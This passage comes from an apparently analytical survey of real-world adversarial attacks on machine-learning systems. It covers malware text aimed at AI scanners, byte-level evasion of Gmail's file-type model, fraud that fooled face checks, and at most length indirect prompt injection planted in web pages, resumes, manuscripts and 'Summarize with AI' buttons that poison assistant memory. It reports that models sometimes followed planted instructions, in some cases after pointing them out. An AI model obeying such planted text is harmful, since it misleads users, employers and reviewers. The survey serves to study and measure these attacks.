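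It is less clear whether these attacks work. When Check Point Research gave Skynet to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the embedded instruction and continued their analysis. Skynet may not have been a serious attack, since it looked unfinished and printed the files it collected on the screen instead of sending them to its owner. Fetterman reports more success for later methods, the best of which steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. ESET and SentinelLABS show what the attackers intended, but neither reports a case where the trick worked on a scanner. Conventional antivirus engines missed the Apple spyware when SentinelLABS wrote about it, but the fake messages can't explain that, because those engines don't follow instructions in text.

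Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes the most detailed test. Cloudflare lets customers run small programs on its network and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its staff found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. To test whether such notices help, they took 100 known malicious or abusive scripts, more than half of them for phishing, inserted between 1 and 1,000 comments at random points, and used seven models to classify the scripts.

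The effect depended on the model and the number of comments. For one of the cheaper models, as few as 20 comments cut the detection rate from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 comments, several models did better again, and one called 91% of the scripts malicious because so many assurances were themselves suspicious. Cloudflare found the lowest detection rate, 53% across all models, when comments made up less than 1% of the file. But comments are most likely to be such a small share of large files, and detection fell to between 12% and 18% for files over 3 megabytes, with or without comments. File size may therefore explain some of the comments' apparent success, and an attacker would probably do better to hide a few malicious lines in a large, harmless software library.

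Text embedded in malware to discourage AI analysis can also help defenders find the malware. Fetterman points out that they can search for the text because it has to be readable to a model. Schneier (2026) notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that such text may disrupt a scanner that passes the start of a file straight to a language model, but ordinary pattern-matching and checks on a program's behaviour still work.

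The Ukrainian case is a clear third-step attempt, and so are the scripts that copied FRUITSHELL's comment if their authors used them on real targets. The tests are first-step evidence about whether the method can work. No published case reaches the fourth step. Cisco Talos, which searches specifically for malware of this type, collected only 84 samples in four families from January 2025 to July 2026.

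### A calculated attack on Gmail's scanner

None of the real attackers described so far appears to have needed gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) looked for a setting where it would make sense for a criminal to use them, and chose the scanner that checks Gmail attachments.

Thorough malware scans are slow, and the volume of mail is enormous. Cisco alone reports blocking 9 million malicious emails an hour. Google therefore starts with a quick check for known malware, then identifies each file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of the tools it uses to identify file types is a neural network called Magika. If an attacker gets Magika to misidentify a malicious PDF, the file goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

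Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail had the same weights, so the researchers, most of them at Google, could calculate gradients directly. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers identified bytes in those regions that they could alter without breaking the file, for example in comments or in the names of files inside a ZIP archive. They used the gradient to find the bytes with the most influence on Magika's output, tried new values for them, kept the version that increased the model's error the most, and repeated this. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases across seven common file types, including PDF, Word and JavaScript files.

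That figure measures success against Magika alone. To get a malicious file through Gmail as a whole, the researchers had to do more work by hand. They started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, altered it to deceive older file-type tools, and removed ".pdf" from its name, since Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to another account they controlled. The renamed file opened correctly on a version of Linux they tested, but some computers wouldn't recognize it as a PDF, and an attacker might have to persuade victims using those computers to rename it.

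The result belongs on the second step of the ladder. The researchers had Gmail's permission and sent the malware only to themselves. They don't claim that criminals had done the same, and they say there are very few cases in which real attackers have used gradients to cause harm. They argue that changing a few bytes to misdirect a file is much easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner, which takes a lot of skilled work. That is a good reason to expect some attackers to eventually find calculation worthwhile. But the attack was so easy largely because Google had published the model it was using, which few security companies do.

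Nasr and colleagues also tested the attack without access to Google's working model. When they built it on a single copy trained from a different random starting point, changing ten bytes fooled the target 35% of the time, compared with 90% when they had the real weights. Attacking several such copies at once raised the success rate again. The researchers then developed a stronger defence, which Google now uses in Gmail. Against it, even an attacker with ample resources succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes.

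### Network intrusion detection

Attackers have much less to work with against a network intrusion detection system, which monitors an organisation's network traffic and alerts staff to anything suspicious. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviewed research published since 2022 and concluded that most of the proposed attacks depend on things an intruder would not have.

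An outsider normally sees neither the model nor its alerts, so they can't query it and learn from the answers. They also can't directly control its input, which is a set of numbers summarizing the traffic, such as the size of the largest packet (packets are the small units in which networks send data). An intruder who wants to raise that number has to send a larger packet, which also changes the average size and the total, and the traffic must still serve the intruder's purpose. A gradient-based attack might call for a larger maximum and a smaller average, which may be impossible to produce together.

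Organisations also retrain these models as traffic changes. In experiments, elShehaby and Matrawy found that regular retraining made gradient-based attacks less effective, even when the training data contained no examples of such attacks. They consider random changes to the traffic more practical because these require no knowledge of the model, although the results are inconsistent.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) assumes, as a worst case, that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which the researchers call highly unrealistic. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that small neural networks with fewer inputs were harder to fool. When the attacker made the largest changes, fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded against a network with one hidden layer and 30 inputs, compared with more than half against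 deeper networks trained specifically to resist attack. These results are preliminary.

They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and Nasr and colleagues cite them for a similar point. The agreement between these papers therefore adds little independent evidence. None of these researchers searched the records of working intrusion detection systems for evasion attempts, as Apruzzese and colleagues did for phishing pages.

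The argument that attackers lack access to the model is strongest when an organisation trains a model on its own traffic and keeps it private. It is weaker when a vendor sells the same trained model to many customers, because attackers might obtain a copy and practise on it unobserved, much as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance's antivirus program.

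## Deception of face checks, cameras and vehicles

An attacker who sends an email or a file controls every byte that reaches the filter, but one standing in front of a camera has less control because the camera records whatever is there. The fraudsters in the Chinese tax case got around this by keeping the camera from switching on.

### The Chinese tax case

China's tax authority uses official invoices to track payments between businesses. To issue them through a government platform, the fraudsters had to pass an identity check that included a face scan on a phone. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives the prosecutors' account of how they did it:

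1. They bought high-definition photographs and personal details of strangers on an online black market.
2. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, shook, blinked and opened their mouths.
3. They played the videos through a specially prepared phone. When the face check began, the phone's camera stayed off and the platform received the video instead.
4. The platform accepted that the person in the photograph was in front of the phone.
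5. A shell company that the group had registered issued false invoices to clients.

According to MITRE's entry on the case, which appears in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the phones ran customised versions of Android and a virtual camera, an app that passes a recording to other apps as if it were live.

The fraudsters in this case probably earned much less than the $77 million usually quoted. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes that figure as money they collected, but prosecutors gave 500 million yuan, about $76 million, as the value of the false invoices. People who sell false invoices earn a fee from each client, not the invoice's face value. The attack succeeded, but nobody has published what the fraudsters gained or what the state lost.

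The people who beat the face check may not have been the ones selling invoices. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report of a press conference by the same prosecutors, describes them as helpers who had used the same method for other customers who wanted to get into government, security, payment and shopping apps.

A remote identity check can be divided into three parts. The document check looks for signs of forgery in an identity card, the face match compares the person with a picture on record, and the liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, often by asking them to blink or turn their head. In the tax case, the face match was correct because the video did show the person on record. The liveness check wrongly passed the video although nobody was in front of the camera, mainly because it relied on the phone to send real camera footage.

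The fraudsters therefore attacked the camera feed, and through it the identity process. This still counts as an adversarial attack, because they manipulated what a machine-learning system received. AVID's label, "adversarial example", fits less well, since they forged evidence that might also have convinced a person watching the video, rather than looking for a quirk in a particular model. The platform's owner could have done more to stop them by verifying the phone than by improving the model.

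In April 2021 police in the city of Hefei broke up a group that made forged videos for people who wanted to register phone cards in other people's names. According to Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), one suspect said that a video cost 2 to 10 yuan, roughly $0.30 to $1.50. The group's computers held more than ten gigabytes of face data, sorted into sets that each contained a selfie, pictures of both sides of an identity card and a picture of the owner holding the card.

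### Bank and government identity checks

Fraudsters have since used similar methods in several countries. In May 2025 Brazil's federal police launched an operation against a group that had broken into accounts on Gov.br, the country's platform for public services. Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no Gov.br* reports five arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, gives a figure of about 3,000 accounts and mentions deepfakes, simulated videos and very realistic masks. In October 2024, police in Brasília broke up a group that had made more than 550 attempts to get into customers' digital bank accounts, according to the business newspaper Empresas & Negócios (2025).

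A third Brazilian group attacked telephone companies. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026), a software-written summary of news reports, describes criminals who used deepfaked faces to take over victims' phone lines and then gained access to their financial accounts. Stolen phone lines are useful to thieves because many banks send security codes to them.

Getting past a face check doesn't always bring in much money. A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform, according to OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). He stole 15,996 yuan, an average of about 700 yuan each, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. In Changsha, a court jailed a student for a year and ten months for making face videos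 that were used to reset victims' payment passwords. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that accomplices supplied the photographs and paid the student a share of the proceeds in cryptocurrency.

From September 2024 to April 2025, a group in Hong Kong used identity cards that their owners had reported lost to apply for accounts at seven banks and payment companies. TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) reports police figures showing that 19 of the 23 applications succeeded. The group then obtained HK$220,000 (about US$28,000) in loans and credit. The accounts were probably worth far more to the group for money laundering, since South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* (2025) reports that police suspect it of laundering more than HK$190 million.

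The Standard's *Police dismantle AI-driven fraud syndicate, arresting 22* describes how this group blended their own faces with those of the cardholders and paired the altered card pictures with selfies. A face-matching model compares the two pictures by turning each face into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. It accepts the pictures as the same person if the angle between their arrows is small enough. Suppose the limit is 60 degrees and the arrows of two strangers are at right angles, so they don't match. A blended face whose arrow lies halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so it matches both. Real blends don't land exactly halfway, but one picture can still pass for two people. The liveness check doesn't stop this, because a real person is taking the selfie.

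The 19 successes in 23 attempts come from one group that police caught, so they don't give the failure rate of Hong Kong's banks. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that an earlier group there opened 54 bank accounts with cards stolen from at least eight people and made up to 90 loan applications, of which lenders granted only four. The two results aren't directly comparable, since opening an account is usually easier than getting a loan.

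### Who measures the rates

Regulators have published trends but few totals. In August 2025, Hong Kong's central bank told banks in HKMA's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025) that those using new detection tools and related practices had improved their ability to detect real-time deepfake attacks "by more than 95% in number". If the number of attempts stayed the same, these banks had been missing almost half of the attacks they now catch. But the letter gives no starting number, so the improvement could be from 20 attacks to 39 or from 2,000 to 3,900. In the United States, the Treasury's financial crimes office has seen more reports of suspected deepfakes from banks since 2023, especially fake identity documents, according to RegReport's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024). Some of that rise may come from bank staff becoming more alert to deepfakes.

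The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has collected cases from police forces. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes criminals who merged victims' and suspects' details into "hybrid" identities to open accounts and get past face recognition. It also describes fraudsters who had used deepfakes to verify their cryptocurrency wallets. In its most expensive case, a faked video conference deceived a person rather than a machine-learning system, and a company's finance chief transferred $25 million.

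Most of the percentages in circulation come from companies that sell identity checks. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025 and attributes one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes. It also reports a 40% annual rise in injection attacks, in which fraudsters feed images or video directly into the verification system, as in the tax case. The remaining attempts used methods such as masks, printed photographs and pictures of a screen. The one-in-five figure is a share of the fraud Entrust detected, not of all its checks, so it leaves out any deepfakes that went undetected. Entrust warns that its data may not reflect the wider market.

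iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) gives a much more dramatic number, for the second half of 2025. A rise of 1,151% means about 12.5 times as many attacks, but the increase could be from 2 to 25 or from 2,000 to 25,000. Percentages like this are common when something was recently very rare. They are good evidence that attackers have begun targeting iPhones and poor evidence of how many do.

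The available tools are less capable than such figures suggest. World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for replacing a camera feed, found on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media. Only five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and only three of those could send their output into a live check. Most were made for entertainment. A common weakness was that the swapped face may smile slightly too late when a check asks the user to smile. Three of the camera tools were free and the other five cost between about $10 and $3,000. Most of the camera tools seemed unlikely to reliably beat modern checks that give unpredictable prompts and inspect the app for tampering. These conclusions rest mostly on the tools' own documentation, though, which may exaggerate what a tool can do or leave out its criminal uses.

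Tests by security companies can also be mistaken for crimes. In December 2025 MITRE added a case to ATLAS in which people used face-swapping and a virtual camera to pass a mobile identity check. Mitchell (2025) explains in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that iProov's own staff did this in a test environment. The case belongs with the laboratory evidence, while the Brazilian and Hong Kong cases are frauds with real victims.

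### Number plates and the cameras that read them

An automatic number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, finds the plate in each picture and converts it to text. Drivers have a financial reason to defeat it. News4JAX's *What license plate covers frames are now illegal* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, complained of people tinting, covering or altering plates to dodge tolls, red-light cameras and police officers. One example was a car whose plate was behind smoked plastic. Such a cover obscures the camera's view of the plate, whatever model reads the picture, and often makes the plate hard for people to read too.

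Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025), which passed the Senate 36 to 0 and the House 115 to 0, changed obscuring a licence plate from a traffic infraction to a second-degree misdemeanour, a minor crime. According to the Florida Senate's summary, buying or owning a device that obscures a plate carries the same penalty, making or selling one carries a higher penalty, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest is a felony. The law took effect on 1 October 2025. Police in Casselberry, near Orlando, said it would help them catch hit-and-run drivers and toll evaders and would keep plates readable for automated systems, according to WOGX's *New Florida license plate law*. The law is evidence that officials consider hidden plates a real problem, but it doesn't show that drivers are using anything more sophisticated than plastic covers.

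Some covers are more sophisticated. Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer who campaigns against plate-reading cameras, designed a transparent sticker with a pattern that confuses the software but leaves the plate readable to people. Hackaday's *A Deep Dive On Creepy Cameras* (2025) explains that, depending on the pattern, the software reads the wrong characters or doesn't notice the plate at all. According to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S*, the sticker was meant to fool YOLOv8, which finds objects in pictures, and OpenALPR, which reads plates. It is a true adversarial example, and Jordan published the code, but it is a demonstration and there is no known case of a toll evader using it. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* says a driver in Florida could go to jail for using it, even though any officer could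 read the plate.

Another project avoids the plate for this reason. Its creator, Swearingen, prints patterns for car bodywork to confuse cameras made by Flock, whose plate readers are widespread in the United States. According to the security company Bitdefender, Swearingen began after wanting to attend a protest without being tracked. Both inventors were motivated by privacy, and both sought publicity, which a toll evader would avoid.

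Other opponents of the cameras use cruder methods. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man named O'Rourke who attached a sign to a roof rake, a long tool for clearing snow, and held it in front of a Flock camera while waving to passing drivers. He copied the idea from a man in Florida who used a pool skimmer. This protects the privacy of passing drivers only while he holds up the rake, and its main effect is that people see him protesting. Others damage the cameras.

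### Cones on driverless cars

The best-known interference with driverless cars was also a protest. In July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to place traffic cones on the bonnets of cars run by Waymo and Cruise, shortly before California regulators voted on whether the companies could expand their paid services. The cars stopped until somebody removed the cone. The group objected to the cars partly because they had blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and it posted videos of the method for others to copy.

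The protesters manipulated what the car's sensors received, so the cone fits a broad definition of an adversarial attack. But the car's software didn't mistake the cone for anything else, and stopping was a reasonable response to an unexpected object on the bonnet. The protesters exploited the caution of the whole system, so a more accurate vision model would have made no difference. They achieved only attention and some inconvenience for the companies. In June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire, which was ordinary vandalism.

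### Hats, clothing and road signs

Researchers have tried to do something much harder, which is to make a model see the wrong thing in the physical world. An attacker who alters a digital image can set each pixel exactly. A printed pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Researchers deal with this by restricting the change δ to the area of a sticker and then simulating many random views of it. If t stands for one such view and y for the correct label, they look for the pattern that makes the average of

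L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

over all the views as large as possible, where L is the model's error as before. The resulting pattern is usually conspicuous, because it has to remain effective in a blurred or distant picture.

In the most famous example, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a model classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had trained the model themselves, and it did not control a vehicle. Two years later, researchers at the security company McAfee used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85, and the car began to speed up. This was a test on a real product, but the researchers made the change by hand, and a human might also have misread the sign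 at a glance. Nobody is known to have used either method to cause a crash, and someone who wanted to cause one could more easily remove the sign.

People who wear patterned hats or clothing to fool a camera rarely know which model it uses. Raff and colleagues note that the hat sticker became much less effective when its designers tried it on other face-recognition models, and that the camera's owner could defeat it by cropping it out of the picture. They also cite tests under realistic conditions in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. Showy garments meant to hide the wearer from cameras also draw attention, as the hat does.

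MITRE staff used a physical disguise to fool a commercial face-identification service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* classes this as an exercise, and the staff also needed valid accounts on the service. People who beat identity checks with animated photographs and blended faces were mostly after money, but no one is publicly known to have profited from an adversarial hat, garment or road sign.

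## Hidden instructions aimed at language models

Indirect prompt injection is one of the easiest adversarial attacks to attempt. A single typed sentence may be enough to fool a language model, and the person who writes it doesn't need to know which model will read it. Fooling a camera requires a pattern that works at a distance and in bad light. Indirect prompt injections are also among the easier attacks to search for, and several groups did so in late 2025 and 2026, so the figures for them are better than for most other attacks.

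### How a model takes text for an order

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page about hotels. The assistant's software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page into one text, usually with markers between them. The model continues this text a word or part of a word at a time, each drawn from the likely continuations of everything before it. Its training included many requests with responses that complied with them. If the page contains a sentence telling the reader to recommend a particular hotel, that sentence looks like a request and makes a complying response more likely.

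The markers help prevent this, because developers train models to give less weight to requests from outside. But the markers are also text, and the model's learned tendency to respect them can fail.

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. A website that looked up customers by name used to paste the name into a command to its database, so someone who typed part of a command instead of a name could make the database run it. Programmers now send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists methods for training models to rank instructions by their source and says they reduce known threats "to some extent".

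The form in which a model receives a page also affects how often it follows planted instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 planted instructions from real websites and gave each page to 13 models in four forms. They asked for a summary and checked by hand whether the model followed the planted instruction instead. Models did so in 3.9% of trials when the page was plain text, and in 1.1% when it came with its underlying code or as a structured snapshot. The code shows that a sentence was hidden, for example in white letters on a white background, and converting the page to plain text removes that clue.

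With the full response from the web server, including technical data that browsers don't display, the rate was only 0.2%. A quarter of those trials ended in errors, mostly because the input was too long for the model, so the low rate doesn't reflect resistance alone.

Models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of trials and the commercial models in 0.6%. In six cases the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The injections were ones that people had actually put on websites, many of them crude, and the models could only write summaries. A skilled attacker targeting a particular product might succeed much more often.

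### Google's search of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. It narrowed the pages down in three stages:

1. Software looked for known phrases, such as those that tell a model to disregard its instructions or that address any AI reading the page.
2. Google's model Gemini judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the surrounding text.
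3. People reviewed what was left.

The later stages were needed because most of the first matches were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Most of the remaining injections fell into six groups. Google showed many of its examples only as pictures, and SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes several of them.

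- Pranks: one page asked AI assistants to talk like a baby bird.
- Guidance: some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context for readers.
- Promotion: businesses told assistants to call them the best, and one elaborate version seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.
- Deterrence: some owners told AI systems to stay away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading, to waste their resources.
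- Data theft: some pages asked for passwords and network addresses, to be sent to an email address.
- Destruction: some pages asked the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer.

Google treated the last two groups as malicious and found little sophistication in either. It saw few attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It did not see significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. It thought the destructive commands were unlikely to succeed.

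Google also repeated the scan on several monthly copies and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the study's most widely repeated result but one of its weakest, because Google gave no counts and didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the copies. A copy of 3 billion pages would contain 50% more malicious instructions than a copy of 2 billion, even if they were equally common in both.

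The study's coverage has limits, most of which Google acknowledged. Common Crawl skips pages that require a log-in and sites that refuse crawlers, so it misses most social media. The archive holds mostly static pages and no private email or documents, which assistants also read. A search for known phrases can't find an injection that uses unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues add that a site's owner could show the planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a page without it.

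### A count of the same archive

Khodayari and colleagues supply the numbers that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 copy of the web, for 3,963 phrases. They then checked the 27,860 matches and found 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages at 285 sites, or about one page in every 124,000 searched.

Two other services, which scan the internet for connected computers, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table sorts them by aim, and its counts add up to more than the total because some injections had several aims.

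| Aim | What the planted text asks for | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Nonsense, endless output or, rarely, harmful commands | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content | No copying of, or training on, personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | A telltale word or action that shows the visitor is a machine | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Dropping the current task for another | 2,632 | 121 |
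| Promotion | Praise, citations or recommendations | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Secrets, or the developer's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl part of the data, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, and the usual target was software that collects web pages in bulk. Many of these operators seem to want AI companies to leave their pages alone, or to collect useless data if they don't, so the main motives are self-protection and protest rather than theft.

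The injections are also repetitive, with 54 wordings accounting for 95% of them and one wording appearing on 548 pages of a single site. Counts of injections can therefore jump when one site owner pastes a line into a template. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 injections with harmful commands, such as deleting files, and 13 that sought data. If Google's malicious category also contained about 170 injections, a 32% rise would mean only about 54 more, which a single owner could add.

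The practice also does not appear to be a sudden surge. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the affected pages, and two-thirds of those copies already contained an injection. This comparison can't show whether the total grew or shrank, because it leaves out pages whose owners removed their injections before October 2025.

### Warnings from security companies

Three security companies published more alarming reports in 2026. Unit 42 concluded that attackers were already using web-based injection and described 12 cases. In one clearly criminal case, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. The seller had made some invisible, encoded others, and repeated the message in several languages. This is the most elaborate real injection in any of these reports, but Unit 42 knew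 of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

The other cases vary widely. A site imitating a well-known betting company called itself the only trusted source, a spa in Costa Rica asked for positive reviews, and a blogger asked any AI reading the page to write the name of a vegetable five million times. Unit 42 grades severity by what would happen if the instruction worked, so it rates a line asking an AI to delete its database "critical" regardless of who wrote it or how unlikely it is to succeed. It also reports that 28.6% of the injections it observed were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but doesn't say how many it observed.

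Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found and published on 22 April 2026. Several read like jokes. One has an instruction to write a poem about corn, another has an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through any summary, and the owner of a third labelled the text as AI humour in the page's code. A page with a request for a secret access key also has an instruction not to give away "the flag", which is what players hunt for in hacking contests, so it may be part of a puzzle. Sewani classifies all ten by the damage they would do.

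Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from mid-2026, describes two campaigns. Whoever ran the first wanted payments. In the second, someone imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and planted text telling models to rank the imitation first.

The three lists overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list a page that asks for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a running-shoe site. Much of the evidence for financial attacks therefore comes from a few pages.

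All three companies sell protection against such pages and mention it in their reports, so they have a reason to describe a joke as an attack. That doesn't make the cases false, and the companies published the addresses so that others could check them. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney), a later Forcepoint article, reports a laboratory test on an unprotected system, though it could easily be mistaken for news of a real incident. Google also has an interest, since it sells an assistant that reads the web and wants people to trust it. Still, its low opinion of the attackers fits the count by Khodayari and colleagues, who had no such product to sell.

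Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani suspects organised tools because several sites share the same wording, but this could also happen if people copied a joke or a defensive line from one another.

### Job applicants

The people who plant text for ordinary advantage are easier to study than criminals, because the text has to name whoever benefits from it.

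The largest dataset concerns job applications. Many employers use software to sort applicants, and some of it now relies on language models. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that employs one of the researchers. The detector first looked for text that a person couldn't see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as the background. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. It flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%.

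Most of those resumes contained no instructions. In 90.5% of the flagged resumes in one collection and 95.7% in the other, the hidden text was only content such as lists of skills or invented experience. These shares imply that about 140 resumes in the whole set, or roughly one in 1,400, contained instructions for a model. Hidden keywords give a model, or a simple keyword search, false information about the applicant, which works even if the model doesn't mistake text for instructions.

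Applicants hid text in resumes before language models were common. In the collection that goes back to 2019, between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes had hidden text in each half-year up to the end of 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. In their summary, they describe a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, repeats this. Zhang and colleagues' half-yearly figures fit a temporary peak better. The number of resumes with hidden text may still be growing, because employers receive more applications.

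The 1% figure could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they estimated that about 86% of the detector's flags were right, which would lower the figure to about 0.9%. They still call it a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some cases. They found nothing hidden in 100 resumes that two detectors had both passed as clean, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among such resumes. At 3%, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 cases in the 61,151 resumes that both passed, more than twice as many as they found in that collection.

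It is unclear how many applicants gained anything from hidden text. *ResumeShield* reports that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many systems sort a resume into fields such as skills and education and then score those fields. It also cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were similar and few others used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. These findings don't show that any particular person got a job this way.

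### Authors and reviewers

Journals and conferences ask experts to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers hand the work to a language model. In July 2025 the news magazine *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for such models in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the known phrases on 7 July and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than the magazine had found.

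Ten of them asked only for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the review in detail, listing the strengths to praise and the trivial faults to mention. Many used identical wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied the idea from each other.

Some authors defended themselves by saying that the text was a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Teachers do set such traps, hiding a request for an odd word in an essay assignment and then looking for that word in the essays. Lin rejects the excuse because someone setting a real trap would ask for something conspicuous and of no use to the author, such as a review of a different paper. In all 18 cases, following the hidden text would have helped the author. One author agreed that the practice was inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper.

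The count of eighteen is a lower bound, and it can't be turned into a rate. An author could send a conference the version with hidden text and post a clean one in public, so Lin could find only papers whose public version still contained the text. Searches of four other preprint sites found no such papers.

The evidence on whether hidden prompts work is mixed. Lin cites research in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer had explicitly asked the model for critical comments. They also have no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper. Researchers have estimated that AI may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences, so hidden prompts had little opportunity to influence most reviews. That may change as conferences officially adopt AI reviewing.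 AAAI, a large conference, gave every paper an AI-written review from its 2026 meeting onward, without a score and alongside human reviews.

### Companies that want a recommendation

Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. The text of the request is in the button's web address. On the sites Microsoft studied, the request included both a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, so if the assistant obeys, the note could influence its answers weeks later.

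Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free software that adds such buttons to a website. Its makers advertise it as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

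The buttons deceive the visitor more than the model. They put their text where the user normally types, so even a model that never obeyed instructions from web pages might follow it. The best protection is to show users what the button has typed, or to ask them before saving anything to memory.

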